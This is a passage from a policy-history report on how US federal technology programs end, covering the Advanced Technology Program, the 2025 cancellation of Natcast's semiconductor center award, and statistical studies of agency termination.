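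The ATP kept receiving money after Clinton left office in January 2001 and could no longer protect it with his veto. George W. Bush proposed suspending new awards and then, from fiscal 2004, requested no money for the program. But the Senate had always been less hostile to it than the House, and the final bills kept restoring some of the money. For fiscal 2007, the Senate committee dropped the program too. Congress never finished that year's regular bill, however, and held most programs at their 2006 levels, so the ATP received another $79 million, 82 percent less than its original 1995 appropriation.

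The America COMPETES Act of 2007 finally ended the ATP and replaced it with a new program, although both chambers of Congress were willing to fund the ATP. Democrats had won control in the 2006 elections, and for fiscal 2008 the House approved $93.1 million for the program and the Senate $100 million. Existing awards continued, and most of the new program's first appropriation went to pay for them.

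Schacht reports that the ATP supported 824 projects, with $2.4 billion in federal money and $2.2 billion from companies. A later report, the Congressional Research Service's *The Technology Innovation Program*, gives the federal total as $1.6 billion. The higher figure must be closer, because GAO's *Advanced Technology Program* (2000) shows about $1.5 billion in federal funding by April 2000, and Congress provided nearly $1 billion more after that.

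### Would companies have done the research anyway?

House appropriators justified their attempts to end the ATP in 1999 and 2000 by saying that it "has not produced a body of evidence" to show that it should exist. NIST had produced many studies. In one, participants in 261 projects named more than 1,200 uses for their technology. But only 24 percent of respondents said they would not have done the work without the grant, and most of the others said it would have gone more slowly.

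In 1996 GAO tried a better test, comparing 89 winners with 34 "near winners", applicants that had come close but received nothing, according to *GAO Report Inconclusive on Impacts of Advanced Technology Program* (AIP's FYI, 1996). Half of the winners said they would have continued without the grant, and half of the near winners had gone ahead without one, though they took longer. GAO also found that 63 percent of applicants had not looked for money anywhere else. Possible funders told about half of the rest that their projects, the kind the ATP existed to support, were too risky or too far from the market.

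The economist Scott Wallsten makes the most serious criticism of such surveys in *The R&D Boondoggle*, where he points out that a company hoping for another grant has no reason to admit that it did not need the last one. He also argued that officials who want successes to show Congress will pick the most promising proposals, which private investors would be most likely to finance.

Wallsten tested the idea on a different program, Small Business Innovation Research, which reserves part of federal research budgets for small companies. He used data on more than 500 firms, some of which had won awards. Better firms win more awards, so comparing winners with other firms would mislead. He instead used differences in how much money each agency had to give away, which affected a firm's chance of winning but not its own plans. Among the publicly traded firms, each award of about $500,000 was associated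 with a fall of about $530,000 in the firm's own research spending. The estimate is based on only 81 observations, and the fall could plausibly be anywhere from under $100,000 to nearly $1 million.

This result does not apply directly to the ATP, which required large companies and joint ventures to share costs, but his point about surveys does, and it suggests that GAO's figure of one half was too low. The near winners are more informative because GAO could ask what they had done. The near winners had also ranked below the winners, so the winners might have found private money even more often. The ATP probably paid for a good deal of research that would have happened anyway, but the public may still have gained from getting it sooner.

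### A replacement without large companies

Critics of the ATP often named its biggest recipients. Moore and Stansel listed IBM, General Electric, Caterpillar and Xerox, companies that could easily pay for their own laboratories. By NIST's count, small businesses or groups they led won almost 68 percent of the awards, though not necessarily the same share of the money.

The Technology Innovation Program was a response to this complaint. Only small and medium-sized companies could apply, and they had to pay half the cost. Universities could be full partners. A single company could receive up to $3 million and a joint venture up to $9 million. Between January 2009 and December 2010 the program made 38 awards worth about $136 million, many of them for sensors to detect damage in bridges and water pipes.

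Excluding large companies won the program few new defenders. In 2011 Obama requested $75 million for it, but the Republican-led House committee and the Democratic-led Senate both left it out of their bills. Obama signed the final law on November 18, and NIST began what it called an "orderly shutdown".

The same law gave $128.4 million to the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, NIST's network of advice centers for small manufacturers. In the 1990s, Republicans had proposed ending both the partnership and the ATP. But by 1997 the partnership had more than 40 centers in over 30 states, and the Republican Congress had chosen to expand it.

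## The National Semiconductor Technology Center, cancelled in 2025

In 2022, about a decade after NIST closed the Technology Innovation Program, Congress provided $11 billion for chip research. That was more than four times what the program and its predecessor, the ATP, had awarded in two decades. Most of the money was to go to the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium of companies, universities and government agencies. In August 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled its $7.4 billion award to Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the center. Congress never voted on the cancellation. The law requiring a center stayed in force, and the department kept the money.

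### What the law required

Congress authorized the center in a defense law for fiscal 2021 and funded it through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The defense law requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the center in collaboration with the Secretary of Defense, and to run it as a consortium that includes companies, the Energy Department and NSF. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), its main duties are to do advanced research and build prototypes, set up a fund with private partners to invest in start-ups, and expand college programs in chip technology.

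The $11 billion also had to cover NIST's own research on measurement and testing and a program in advanced packaging, the techniques for joining several chips so that they work together. NIST could also choose to set up as many as three manufacturing institutes. An Industrial Advisory Committee, with members from companies, federal laboratories and universities, would assess all of this work.

### Natcast and its plans

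In April 2023 the Commerce Department announced that it expected an independent nonprofit, which did not yet exist, to run the center. The department chose a five-person committee, which chose a board of trustees, and that October the trustees incorporated the organization that became Natcast. In January 2025 the department announced an award of up to $6.3 billion over ten years for Natcast to operate the center, in addition to $1.1 billion for packaging.

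*Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, advised the center's planners to copy much of SEMATECH's model, including industry leadership, a nonprofit operator, flexible grants instead of contracts with fixed targets, and engineers on loan from member companies. Natcast fitted the model in that it was a nonprofit, drew most of its trustees from industry, and planned to combine central facilities with research elsewhere. The planners could also avoid repeating SEMATECH's costly attempt to save purely American suppliers, because the CHIPS Act allowed companies to work with partners from friendly countries.

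Chip makers had formed SEMATECH and shared its cost, but officials designed Natcast and the government provided almost all of its funds. Its founders hoped it would rely less on public money over time. In *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, Zhang (2025) reports that some of them looked to imec as a model. Imec, a Belgian research center, started in 1984 entirely on public money and by 2024 received 75 percent of its budget from industry. A former member of the advisory committee told Zhang that Natcast would eventually have had to support itself.

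Natcast opened its membership in the fall of 2024 and had 200 members within a year. Paying members would be able to use shared equipment, apply for research money and join training programs. Natcast planned three main facilities, which would help companies take an idea from a university laboratory to a production line:

- **Albany, New York.** Natcast awarded $825 million to NY Creates, which owns a chip research complex there, to give members access to machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.
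- **Arizona.** A new building near Arizona State University's packaging project would let members make and test prototypes.
- **California.** A design center would provide secure computing services and a place for members to work together.

### The letter of August 2025

Natcast's work had stalled months before the cancellation. People who had overseen it told Zhang that from the start of the Trump administration, Commerce officials withheld the approvals Natcast needed for its research agenda, new awards and facilities.

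On August 25, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Natcast's chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, declaring the department's agreements with Natcast "void ab initio", meaning they had never had legal force (Lutnick 2025). He based this on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which forbids an agency from setting up a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it.

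The agreement had no termination for convenience clause, so the department needed to argue that it had never been valid. Lutnick complained that the government could end the agreement only for certain reasons and through certain procedures, and that it had to pay Natcast every year and whenever Natcast reached a milestone. He also objected that Biden's officials had signed it on January 16, 2025, four days before Trump took office, "purporting to tie future administrations' hands."

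The timing of the January signing looks less suspicious given the earlier agreements. Natcast (2025) dated its long-term agreement with the department to April 2024, and GAO found that the two had been signing award agreements since November 2023. But the January signing committed most of the money, and officials knew by then that a new administration would inherit it.

Lutnick also accused Biden's officials of favoritism. He wrote that most of Natcast's executives and many of its trustees had worked for the department or served on its advisory committee, and he publicly called Natcast a "slush fund that did nothing but line the pockets of Biden loyalists." The best evidence of favoritism concerns one trustee, a political appointee who had advised the previous Commerce Secretary. According to the Justice Department, this person helped write the plan for the center and pick the selection committee,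 which then chose the same person as a trustee. The complaint about the advisory committee is weaker because its members represented the industry and the universities, where a chip research center would naturally recruit. Lutnick did not identify any money that Natcast had misspent.

Natcast replied in a letter to its members on September 4. It called itself nonpartisan, noted that an outside auditor had recently approved its accounts, and said that it had submitted 119 milestones and other required items to the department. It added that the department approved its operating budget and had to agree before Natcast could release money for major projects. Natcast did not address the legal argument in the letter, but asked the department to make full use of what it had already built.

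Natcast laid off its staff and shut down that month, and the award to Albany ended too. Lutnick had announced that he was "clawing back" $7.4 billion, but Natcast had received only a small part of that. The department recovered most of what it had paid.

### Testing the legal argument

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, had told Commerce on August 20 that Natcast's creation was unlawful. It set out its reasons on September 2 in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). To show a violation, the office had to establish that Congress had not specifically authorized Natcast, that Commerce had created it, and that Natcast was acting as an agency.

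The office's case on authorization is strong. The law calls for a consortium and lets the Secretary sign many kinds of agreements, but it does not mention a corporation to run the center. In the same 2022 law, Congress told the Secretary of Energy to set up a nonprofit foundation, so it probably left out a corporation for the chip center on purpose.

The office had a harder time showing that the department had created Natcast, because private citizens had signed the papers. It noted that the department had chosen the selection committee and given the trustees a 249-page guidebook. The guidebook contained draft bylaws, internal policies and a tax application, and Natcast's own documents followed the drafts closely. The office reasoned that an agency cannot have private people create a corporation that it could not lawfully create itself.

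The office had previously taken a more lenient view. In 2006 it considered a foundation planned under a lumber settlement with Canada. American officials would choose a group of private citizens, who would then choose the board, and the office thought this probably did not amount to setting up a corporation. Under Biden, it relied on that opinion when it informally told Commerce that the plan for Natcast was lawful, but it warned that the question was close and the legal risk considerable. In 2025 it called the 2006 passage imprecise and withdrew its advice to Commerce. The guidebook gives some support to the new position.

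Natcast resembled an agency in that it did a job Congress had assigned to the department, using money Congress had given the department. Lutnick described Natcast as unaccountable, although the department had been able to halt much of its work by withholding approvals. Natcast's defenders could cite this as proof of oversight, but that control also made Natcast look more like part of the government. The office thought that a lack of control would not have saved Natcast either, because Congress had passed the 1945 act partly to stop corporations from spending federal money without supervision.

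The weakest step in Lutnick's argument is the inference that if Natcast was created unlawfully, its contract was void. The office wrote only that the way Natcast was created "could, under certain circumstances," affect the department's contracts with it, and did not decide whether it had. Lutnick treated the point as settled. But in one of the two cases the office cited on this question, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that a Navy contract with AT&T was not void merely because officials had violated a spending law in awarding it.

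The office also gave little weight to the harm a reversal would cause. It reasoned that only Natcast had relied on the earlier advice, that Natcast had drawn only $50 million, and that its leaders knew the risks. But NY Creates had been hiring staff and acquiring equipment under its award, and New York State had committed $1 billion to expand the site. GAO later found that $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases.

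No court appears to have tested the argument. GAO reviewed the cancellation a year later and reported no lawsuit. Natcast was poorly placed to sue, since nearly all its money came from the department it would have been suing. Even if it had won, it might have received only damages, and its staff would already have left.

### The manufacturing institute and the packaging awards

The department ended two other chip research awards and stopped paying on a third. The table is based on GAO's account of the program as of July 2026.

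| Activity | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center, run by Natcast | $7.4 billion award | Declared void in August 2025 |
| Manufacturing institute, run by Semiconductor Research Corporation | $285 million award | Terminated for convenience in December 2025 |
| One packaging project | $100 million award | Terminated in April 2026, before any payment |
| Two other packaging projects | $100 million award each | Undecided |
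| NIST's own measurement research, 65 projects | $347.3 million spent | Continuing |

Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry nonprofit that had managed university research for SEMATECH, was setting up an institute for "digital twins". These are computer models of a factory or machine that use live data from the real one, so engineers can test changes on the model first. The corporation had registered more than 100 members and planned seven regional centers. A department official told GAO that the award did not match the administration's priorities. The institute closed in February 2026, and the corporation laid off more than two-thirds of its employees.

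This cancellation helps show how much the legal case against Natcast mattered. The corporation was decades old, so nobody could say that Commerce had created it illegally. Its award still ended, because the agreement had a termination for convenience clause. A sounder legal structure alone would therefore not have protected Natcast, although it might have forced the department to negotiate or to find fault with Natcast's work.

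The packaging awards went to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University in January 2025. The department paid one of the three $11.3 million for work through April 2025. That recipient kept meeting milestones until February 2026 without further payment, then stopped work. Another had received nothing by July 2026, when officials were still deciding whether to change or cancel its award. The department had not formally ended either award. GAO did not say which recipient was which.

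The department also let the Industrial Advisory Committee lapse in November 2025 and closed a group in which companies shared measurement data. NIST's internal research continued. By May 2026 its projects had led to 91 publications and 25 new or proposed technical standards.

### What GAO found

The three cancelled awards totaled about $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had provided. Four years after the appropriation, the department had spent $506.8 million, or about 5 percent. More than two-thirds of that had gone to NIST's own research and another $79.2 million to administration. The spending total appears to leave out $17.3 million paid to the manufacturing institute, whose final costs the department was still working out.

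GAO concluded that the department had lost $64.1 million and at least two years of planning, and that it had changed course without a detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. GAO did not say that the department lacked the power to cancel the awards, and it did not judge whether Natcast would have succeeded. It made three recommendations, asking for plans and dates for the center, the packaging program and the advisory committee. The department agreed to all three and has until August 2027 to act on them.

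Congress provided the money in August 2022, but the Biden administration did not sign the main agreement with Natcast until January 2025. If it had moved faster, the center might have had working laboratories and paying members by the time the new administration arrived.

### The new center and the awards to companies

In April 2026 the department released NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026), which put the CHIPS Research and Development Office, part of NIST, in charge of the center. The center's members will include companies that win awards from the office, several federal agencies and anyone else the office invites. The office's director can change the charter at any time, and the charter commits no money.

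Running the center inside the department avoids the legal objection to Natcast, and the law does not require an independent operator. The charter repeats the law's requirements for research, investment and training almost word for word, but GAO found few details about how the office would meet them. In May 2026 officials said they had not yet discussed the center with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or NSF, although the charter names all three as members. They had also set up the investment fund without the private partners the law calls for.

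The office funds companies through NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), an open invitation for proposals first issued in September 2025. Projects must cost at least $10 million, and the office may require a company to give it shares, royalties or part of its revenue. Since April the office has also been able to invest in a company without tying the money to a particular project. DLA Piper's *CHIPS R&D Office reshapes pathways for semiconductor R&D and investment* (2026), a law firm's guide for applicants, concludes that the changes give officials more discretion and put more emphasis on bringing products to market.

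By July 2026 the department had made three final awards. SandboxAQ received $500 million to search for new chip materials with AI, I-Pulse received $250 million for chips that work in harsh conditions, and xLight received $150 million for a new light source for printing chips. All three agreed to give the government shares. Nine preliminary awards for quantum computing totaled about $2 billion. At the end of July the department signed letters of intent for another $874 million with companies including GlobalFoundries (Jamison, 2026, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*).

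The awards have continued since GAO's report. In September, GlobalFoundries signed a final agreement for $375 million in quantum research funding, to be paid over five years as the company reaches milestones (Evertiq, *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award*, 2026). Letters of intent with four companies cover up to $389 million for the supply of energy-related chips (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies*, 2026). In November, the quantum computing companies Atom Computing and Diraq signed final awards of up to $100 million and $38 million (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026; NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

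By late October the department had awarded or proposed at least $4.2 billion, more than half of what it had cancelled. It has given out money much faster than Natcast did. But GAO found that the department had not explained how the awards it made by July fit into the programs Congress ordered.

### The case for the change

The administration has a serious argument about accountability. Congress gave the money to a department whose head answers to the president and to congressional committees. Natcast's founders wanted to protect it from what a former adviser called the "vagaries of annual government funding" so that it could plan for decades. That would help the research, but it would also make it harder for voters to change how billions of dollars are spent. The ten-year agreement is a clear example of this problem, because it was signed in the last week of the previous administration and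 had no termination for convenience clause.

Paul Dabbar, the deputy secretary, also said the new process would move "on a business-like timeline" and use all the money Congress had provided. Officials promised taxpayers a return, and NIST staff compared the process to venture capital. If a company succeeds, the public will own part of it, which was not true of the companies the ATP supported. Some of Natcast's critics wanted the center to survive. *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, a policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, called the center cautious and too dependent on consensus, but asked for bolder research and continued funding beyond the first five years.

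The awards do not replace what the center was supposed to provide. When the department asked the industry in 2022 what it needed, respondents asked for more places where companies could do research together, among other things. A grant to one company produces technology that the company owns, and the company might have done the work anyway, a concern that was raised about the ATP for two decades. Two former Commerce officials told Zhang that they expected the money to speed up product development at private firms at the expense of riskier, exploratory research. Another said there might be no right or wrong choice between spending the money quickly and building a lasting institution, but that companies had given years to Natcast and many would not want to start again.

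The new process also does little to prevent favoritism. One office reviews the proposals, decides which companies to invest in and negotiates the government's share, and by July 2026 the outside advisory committee had been inactive for months. The previous administration's selection committee could be criticized because officials had picked its members, but it did give politicians somewhat less direct control over the money.

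### Ending an operator but not a program

Congress ended the supersonic airliner, the Clinch River reactor and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, but it was the executive branch that shut down the organization running the National Semiconductor Technology Center in 2025. It kept the appropriation and used it for a different kind of support. Because it intended to spend the money, it avoided the kind of impoundment dispute that Nixon lost.

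The closest precedent is Strategic Computing, whose managers also redirected money without asking Congress. Unlike that program, the chip center has its own law, which sets out its duties and who must take part. The department can meet some of those requirements on paper, as it does with the charter, and GAO can only recommend that it do more. Congress could require more by writing conditions into the department's next appropriation, or change the law to fit what the department is doing.

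The new awards will be easier to stop than Natcast's agreement was supposed to be. Many are still only letters of intent. For projects with several stages, the office commits money only to the first, and later stages depend partly on whether the work still fits its priorities. A future administration with different priorities could therefore drop many of these projects without arguing that they were illegal.

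## What made termination possible

Eleven of the endings described so far are similar enough to compare. In the first table, control is unified if one party held the White House and both houses of Congress. Ages run from the year of the founding decision to the year of the decisive vote, order or last operation. The SEMATECH entry covers only the subsidy because the consortium itself continued.

| Program | Years | Age | Who ended it | Control at the start | Control at the end |
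|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1961–1972 | 11 | NASA and the White House | Unified, Democratic | Divided |
| Supersonic transport (SST) | 1963–1971 | 8 | Congress | Unified, Democratic | Divided |
| Clinch River reactor | 1970–1983 | 13 | Congress | Divided | Divided |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 1980–1985 | 5 | Congress | Unified, Democratic | Divided |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | 10 | DARPA's managers | Divided | Unified, Democratic |
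| NSFNET backbone | 1986–1995 | 9 | NSF | Divided | Divided |
| SEMATECH's subsidy | 1987–1996 | 9 | The member companies | Divided | Divided |
| Advanced Technology Program (ATP) | 1988–2007 | 19 | Congress | Divided | Divided |
| Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP) | 1992–1996 | 4 | Congress | Divided | Divided |
| Technology Innovation Program | 2007–2011 | 4 | Congress | Divided | Divided |
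| Natcast's chip center | 2022–2025 | 3 | Commerce Department | Unified, Democratic | Unified, Republican |

The second table covers the circumstances.

| Program | What had changed around it | Main defenders near the end | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | The landing had succeeded, and Vietnam strained the budget | Lunar scientists | Launch site and leftover spacecraft |
| SST | Noise fears grew, and airlines had other jets to pay for | Nixon, Boeing, Washington's senators | Almost nothing |
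| Clinch River | Uranium was cheap and electricity demand slowed | Reagan, Howard Baker, utilities, unions | Smaller breeder research |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Oil and gas prices fell | A few sponsors | Signed contracts and one large plant |
| Strategic Computing | Military research budgets shrank and AI disappointed | DARPA's AI managers | Parallel computing, speech research, Navy software |
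| NSFNET | Companies wanted to sell the same service | Almost nobody opposed the closure | The network, in private hands |
| SEMATECH | American chip makers had recovered | Clinton, for one last budget | The consortium |
| ATP | A new Democratic majority wanted a redesign | Members of both chambers | Existing awards and a successor program |
| TRP | Republicans had won Congress | Clinton, weakly | Smaller programs in the military services |
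| Technology Innovation Program | Republicans had won the House | Obama | Nothing beyond the awards already made |
| Natcast | The other party had won everything | Member companies, former officials | The law and most of the money |

Congress ended six of the eleven programs, federal agencies ended four, and SEMATECH's companies gave up their own subsidy. The median age of the programs when they ended was nine years. Whether any of this is unusual depends on how often federal organizations end in general.

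### How often federal agencies end

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the best-known early count of agency terminations in 1976. He compared the agencies in the executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that 27 of 421, about 6 percent, no longer existed. Lewis pointed out that this method missed agencies created after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

Dividing by all 421 agencies also understates the death rate. Only 175 of them existed in 1923, and the others were listed because they still existed in 1973. The 27 deaths were therefore 15 percent of the agencies that could have died during the fifty years.

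Lewis avoided both problems by listing every agency in the government's official manual that began after 1945, apart from advisory bodies and a few other types. Of 426 agencies, 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997, which is 59 percent, though his article gives 62. He defined termination broadly, counting any agency that lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even if its staff carried on the work elsewhere.

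Political scientists usually express this risk as a hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. Lewis's main analysis covers 251 endings over 6,477 years of agency life, an average of 3.9 percent a year.

### From coefficients to risks

Lewis then asked what raised or lowered the hazard rate. He used a Cox model, a standard method for studying survival, which has this form:

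hazard at age *t* = baseline hazard at age *t* × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* describes the agency or its circumstances, and most are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model estimates the coefficients, *b*. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the hazard ratio, the factor by which that circumstance multiplies the risk.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
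| President from a different party than at creation | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| House majority from a different party than at creation | 0.26 | 1.3 (weak evidence) |
| Unified government | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| War | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Agency designed to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| Agency created by statute | −0.73 | 0.48 |
| Agency with its own line in the budget | −0.14 | 0.87 (weak evidence) |

An agency facing the average termination risk of 3.9 percent a year has a 67 percent chance of lasting ten years. If a president from the other party serves throughout, the annual risk rises to 6.6 percent and the chance falls to 51 percent. If Congress created the agency by law, the annual risk falls from 3.9 to 1.9 percent and the chance of lasting ten years rises to 83 percent.

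The risk of termination rises most when unified control of government passes from one party to the other. Lewis puts the combined increase at 236 percent, which matches the sum of the separate percentage increases. But the effects multiply in this kind of model, and his coefficients imply a risk nearly five times the baseline.

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed 2,059 federal domestic programs, rather than organizations, and found that a program was more likely to end when the party that had controlled Congress at its creation lost seats. A seat count can detect changes that Lewis's yes-or-no measure misses, because a party can lose many seats and keep its majority.

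### Why the risk rises before it falls

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that a government bureau becomes safer from termination as it ages because it has had time to gain supporters. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) tested this argument with Lewis's data and offered a different theory.

In their account, politicians learn about an agency mostly from its occasional failures. One scandal might be bad luck, and a closed agency is hard to rebuild, so politicians have reason to wait for more evidence. If so, few agencies will close in their first year. More will close once failures have accumulated, and the risk will then fall because the agencies that remain have mostly proved acceptable.

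Carpenter and Lewis found roughly this pattern, with the risk highest in an agency's fifth year. The exact age is uncertain, because their estimate for the second year is about as high and they give the twelfth year in their conclusion. The early rise is also modest. In the version of their analysis with the fewest assumptions about the curve, the difference between the first and fifth years is barely statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

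They also found that deficits protect agencies. A deficit $100 billion larger, in 1995 dollars, was associated with about a one-third lower risk of termination. They attribute this to the upfront costs of closing an agency, which include paying departing staff, compensating the agency's supporters and moving its duties elsewhere. The evidence that deficits matter is weaker than the evidence for party control. The deficit effect shrank when they controlled for the number of new agencies created each year, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant.

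In the same study, agencies' risk of termination was also more than 60 percent higher under unified government, when the president and Congress could agree more easily.

### How the eleven programs compare

Nine of the eleven programs ended under divided government, but this is weak evidence against these studies. Government was divided in about 70 percent of the years from 1971 to 2025, so about eight of the eleven would be expected to end under divided government by chance. The table is too small to show whether divided government protects programs or endangers them.

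Nine of the eleven also ended under a president from a different party than the one in office when they began. That fits Lewis's finding, but party is a poor guide to what these presidents wanted. Nixon fought for the SST, which Kennedy had started. Clinton had expanded the TRP, and Obama requested money for the Technology Innovation Program, which began under George W. Bush. Congress ended these three programs and Clinch River, which both Nixon and Reagan supported, although the sitting president had asked to keep each one.

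Turnover in Congress explains the early cases just as poorly. Democratic Congresses approved the SST and Clinch River, and Democrats also cast most of the Senate votes that ended them. In both cases, members had changed their minds or the issue had changed.

Natcast fits the statistical pattern best. Its money came from a unified Democratic government, and a unified Republican government cancelled its award within eight months of taking office.

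Deficits did not protect the projects, although Carpenter and Lewis found that they protect agencies. Clinch River ended just after the fiscal year with the largest deficit, relative to the economy, since 1946. The deficit was still a major concern when Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, and it exceeded $1 trillion when Congress dropped the Technology Innovation Program.

The learning theory fits only some of the cases. It fits the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress watched for a few years before closing. But in an interview with Michaud (*LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*), the economist Linda Cohen said it was clear by 1975 that the assumptions behind Clinch River were no longer true. Congress kept paying for the project for another eight years, so lack of evidence did not delay the decision. Natcast also doesn't fit, because the department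 cancelled its award before it had opened its main laboratories, when there was still little to judge.

The protection a founding law gives is easier to see. Strategic Computing had no founding law, but the ATP did, and the program survived eight years in which the House or its appropriators proposed no funding for it. The chip law gave Natcast no such protection because it does not name Natcast.

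### Projects end differently from agencies

Most of the statistical work on termination concerns agencies. Reactors and airliners are projects with a planned end product, so the best comparison is with weapons programs. McNicol (2017), in *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations*, examined all 312 programs in a database of major weapons programs that entered full development between fiscal 1965 and 2009. The government cancelled 58 of them, or 19 percent, on average five and a half years after they entered full development.

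Cancellations clustered in periods when the Pentagon's budget for buying equipment was falling. The government cancelled 21 programs between fiscal 1986 and 1994, when that budget fell by about 65 percent, and 11 more between 2009 and 2013, when it fell again. It cancelled an average of 2.3 programs a year in those 14 years, compared with about 0.7 a year in the other 38. McNicol calculated that the probability of so many cancellations by chance was 0.003 in the first period and 0.04 in the second.

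A project is a better target than an agency for people who need savings quickly. When the government closes an agency, it usually still has to do the agency's work. Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, told Congress in 1996 that abolishing her department would save little because most of its duties would continue. Stopping a half-built reactor avoids the cost of finishing it and leaves no work that the government must continue.

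A project is in danger when its own part of the budget shrinks, as NASA's did in the late 1960s. A large federal deficit alone doesn't force the government to end any project, because spending on almost everything can rise at the same time.

Congress was less important in the weapons cases. McNicol traced 44 of the 58 cancellations to the military services or the Secretary of Defense's office, four to the White House and ten to Congress. Some of the Pentagon's decisions probably anticipated action by Congress, since a service that gives up a doomed program itself has more say over what happens to the money.

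The ATP was more like an agency than a project. It ran competitions year after year, had no final task to complete, and passed its money through a permanent laboratory. It also lasted longer than any other program in the table.

### Why failing projects linger

The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll developed the most influential explanation of how politics distorts these programs. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) studied the supersonic transport (SST), communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, synthetic fuels and photovoltaics (solar cells). Only the satellites proved worthwhile in cost-benefit terms, though Cohen also counted photovoltaics as a technical success.

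She called the other four programs failures because officials learned that the technology probably would not work commercially and did not change course. She did not base this on the money they lost, since research is uncertain and she thought it unfair to judge a program by its commercial results alone. At Clinch River, the rising cost of the plant forced cuts in the breeder research that might have been useful later.

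Cohen and Noll argue that the politics of jobs makes bad projects hard to end. A company that abandons a bad project answers to its owners, but elected officials also have to face the workers and contractors who lose out. Requiring companies to share the cost is supposed to solve this problem, because a bad project should collapse when its private partners leave. Cohen and Noll thought this could work for small projects. With large ones, Congress tends to pay the partners' share as well, as it did with the SST and Clinch River.

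Successful projects can also be cancelled because they hurt companies that did not take part. Noll (2003) says in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* that the government cancelled its work on broadcast satellites and photovoltaics too early, once the technologies began to create losers. He adds that officials prefer not to fund several competing approaches at once, since some of the companies would visibly fail. This makes the government more likely to pay for one approach that the whole industry accepts, and to miss radical ideas from outsiders.

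Cohen gave a simpler explanation for the fall in spending on alternative energy. Oil became cheap, voters stopped caring, and "funding dropped like a rock". That fits the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which lost its funding when the oil price fell and had few successful projects for competitors to resent. The theory about losers is more useful for the ATP, whose critics complained that the government was favoring some companies over their rivals.

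The theory is also weak on the SST and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which both ended in eight years or less. That is not especially slow for a large federal program. Clinch River and the shuttle fit the theory much better. In 1995, Cohen and Noll wondered whether a serious failure at SEMATECH would only bring it more federal money. The consortium's attempt to save American lithography did fail, but the member companies took over its whole cost.

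Regulation magazine quotes them as saying that the synthetic fuels program "had a quality of madness to it" and that "project after project failed". That criticism is fair for the production targets, but the plants had more mixed results, since Cool Water and Great Plains both worked technically.

Local jobs explain only some of the votes in Cohen and Noll's data. According to an essay in The American Prospect, they found that local benefits did not affect how members of Congress voted when those benefits were small, and that party and ideology mattered more than contracts for very large projects. Local spending therefore influenced votes most for mid-sized projects, and its influence grew once people held the jobs. Before a program starts, the jobs are only promised, so questions about its costs and benefits get the most serious consideration then.

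### Six conditions

The cases suggest six conditions that make it easier to end a program. For each condition, the table gives examples of programs that ended when it held, programs that ended without it, and programs that continued despite it.

| Condition | Ended with it | Ended without it | Continued in spite of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original reason had gone | Apollo, Clinch River, Synthetic Fuels Corporation, SEMATECH | ATP, Natcast | Clinch River from 1975 to 1983 |
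| Private partners would not risk their money | SST, Clinch River, Synthetic Fuels Corporation | NSFNET, SEMATECH | SST from 1963 to 1971 |
| The supporters were divided | Apollo, Clinch River, TRP | NSFNET | SEMATECH in the early 1990s |
| The program had a finish line | Apollo, NSFNET, SEMATECH | SST, TRP, Natcast | The clean coal program of 1985 |
| New people had taken power | Strategic Computing, TRP, Natcast | NSFNET, SEMATECH | ATP after 1995 and again after 2001 |
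| Leaving was cheap | Synthetic Fuels Corporation, TRP, Natcast | Clinch River | NIST's advice centers for manufacturers |

**Losing its rationale** makes a program vulnerable but does not determine when it ends. Apollo's supporters lost their argument on the day of the landing, but the cuts had already started. Clinch River's supporters found new arguments, such as energy security, and kept defending the project. Losing a rationale seems to matter most when anyone can observe the loss. Everyone could see the price of oil, while experts disputed the future price of uranium.

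A lack of private partners is strong evidence against a project meant to produce something companies will buy. This evidence was available about the SST in 1963, but the government responded by offering the manufacturers better terms. The evidence became decisive only after opponents had made the subsidy a public issue. The two smoothest endings were those of NSFNET and SEMATECH, where the government could leave because private funders were willing to pay.

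**Supporters were divided** in most cases where Congress forced a program to end. Conservatives turned against Clinch River, and the lunar scientists opposed the shuttle. But supporters of every large program quarrel, so it is easy to find divisions afterward and give them too much weight.

A **planned end date** has the best statistical support. Lewis found that agencies designed to be temporary were 3.7 times as likely to end in a given year as others. This is partly true by definition, because temporary agencies are meant to close. Many do close, although the clean coal program outlived its planned three years.

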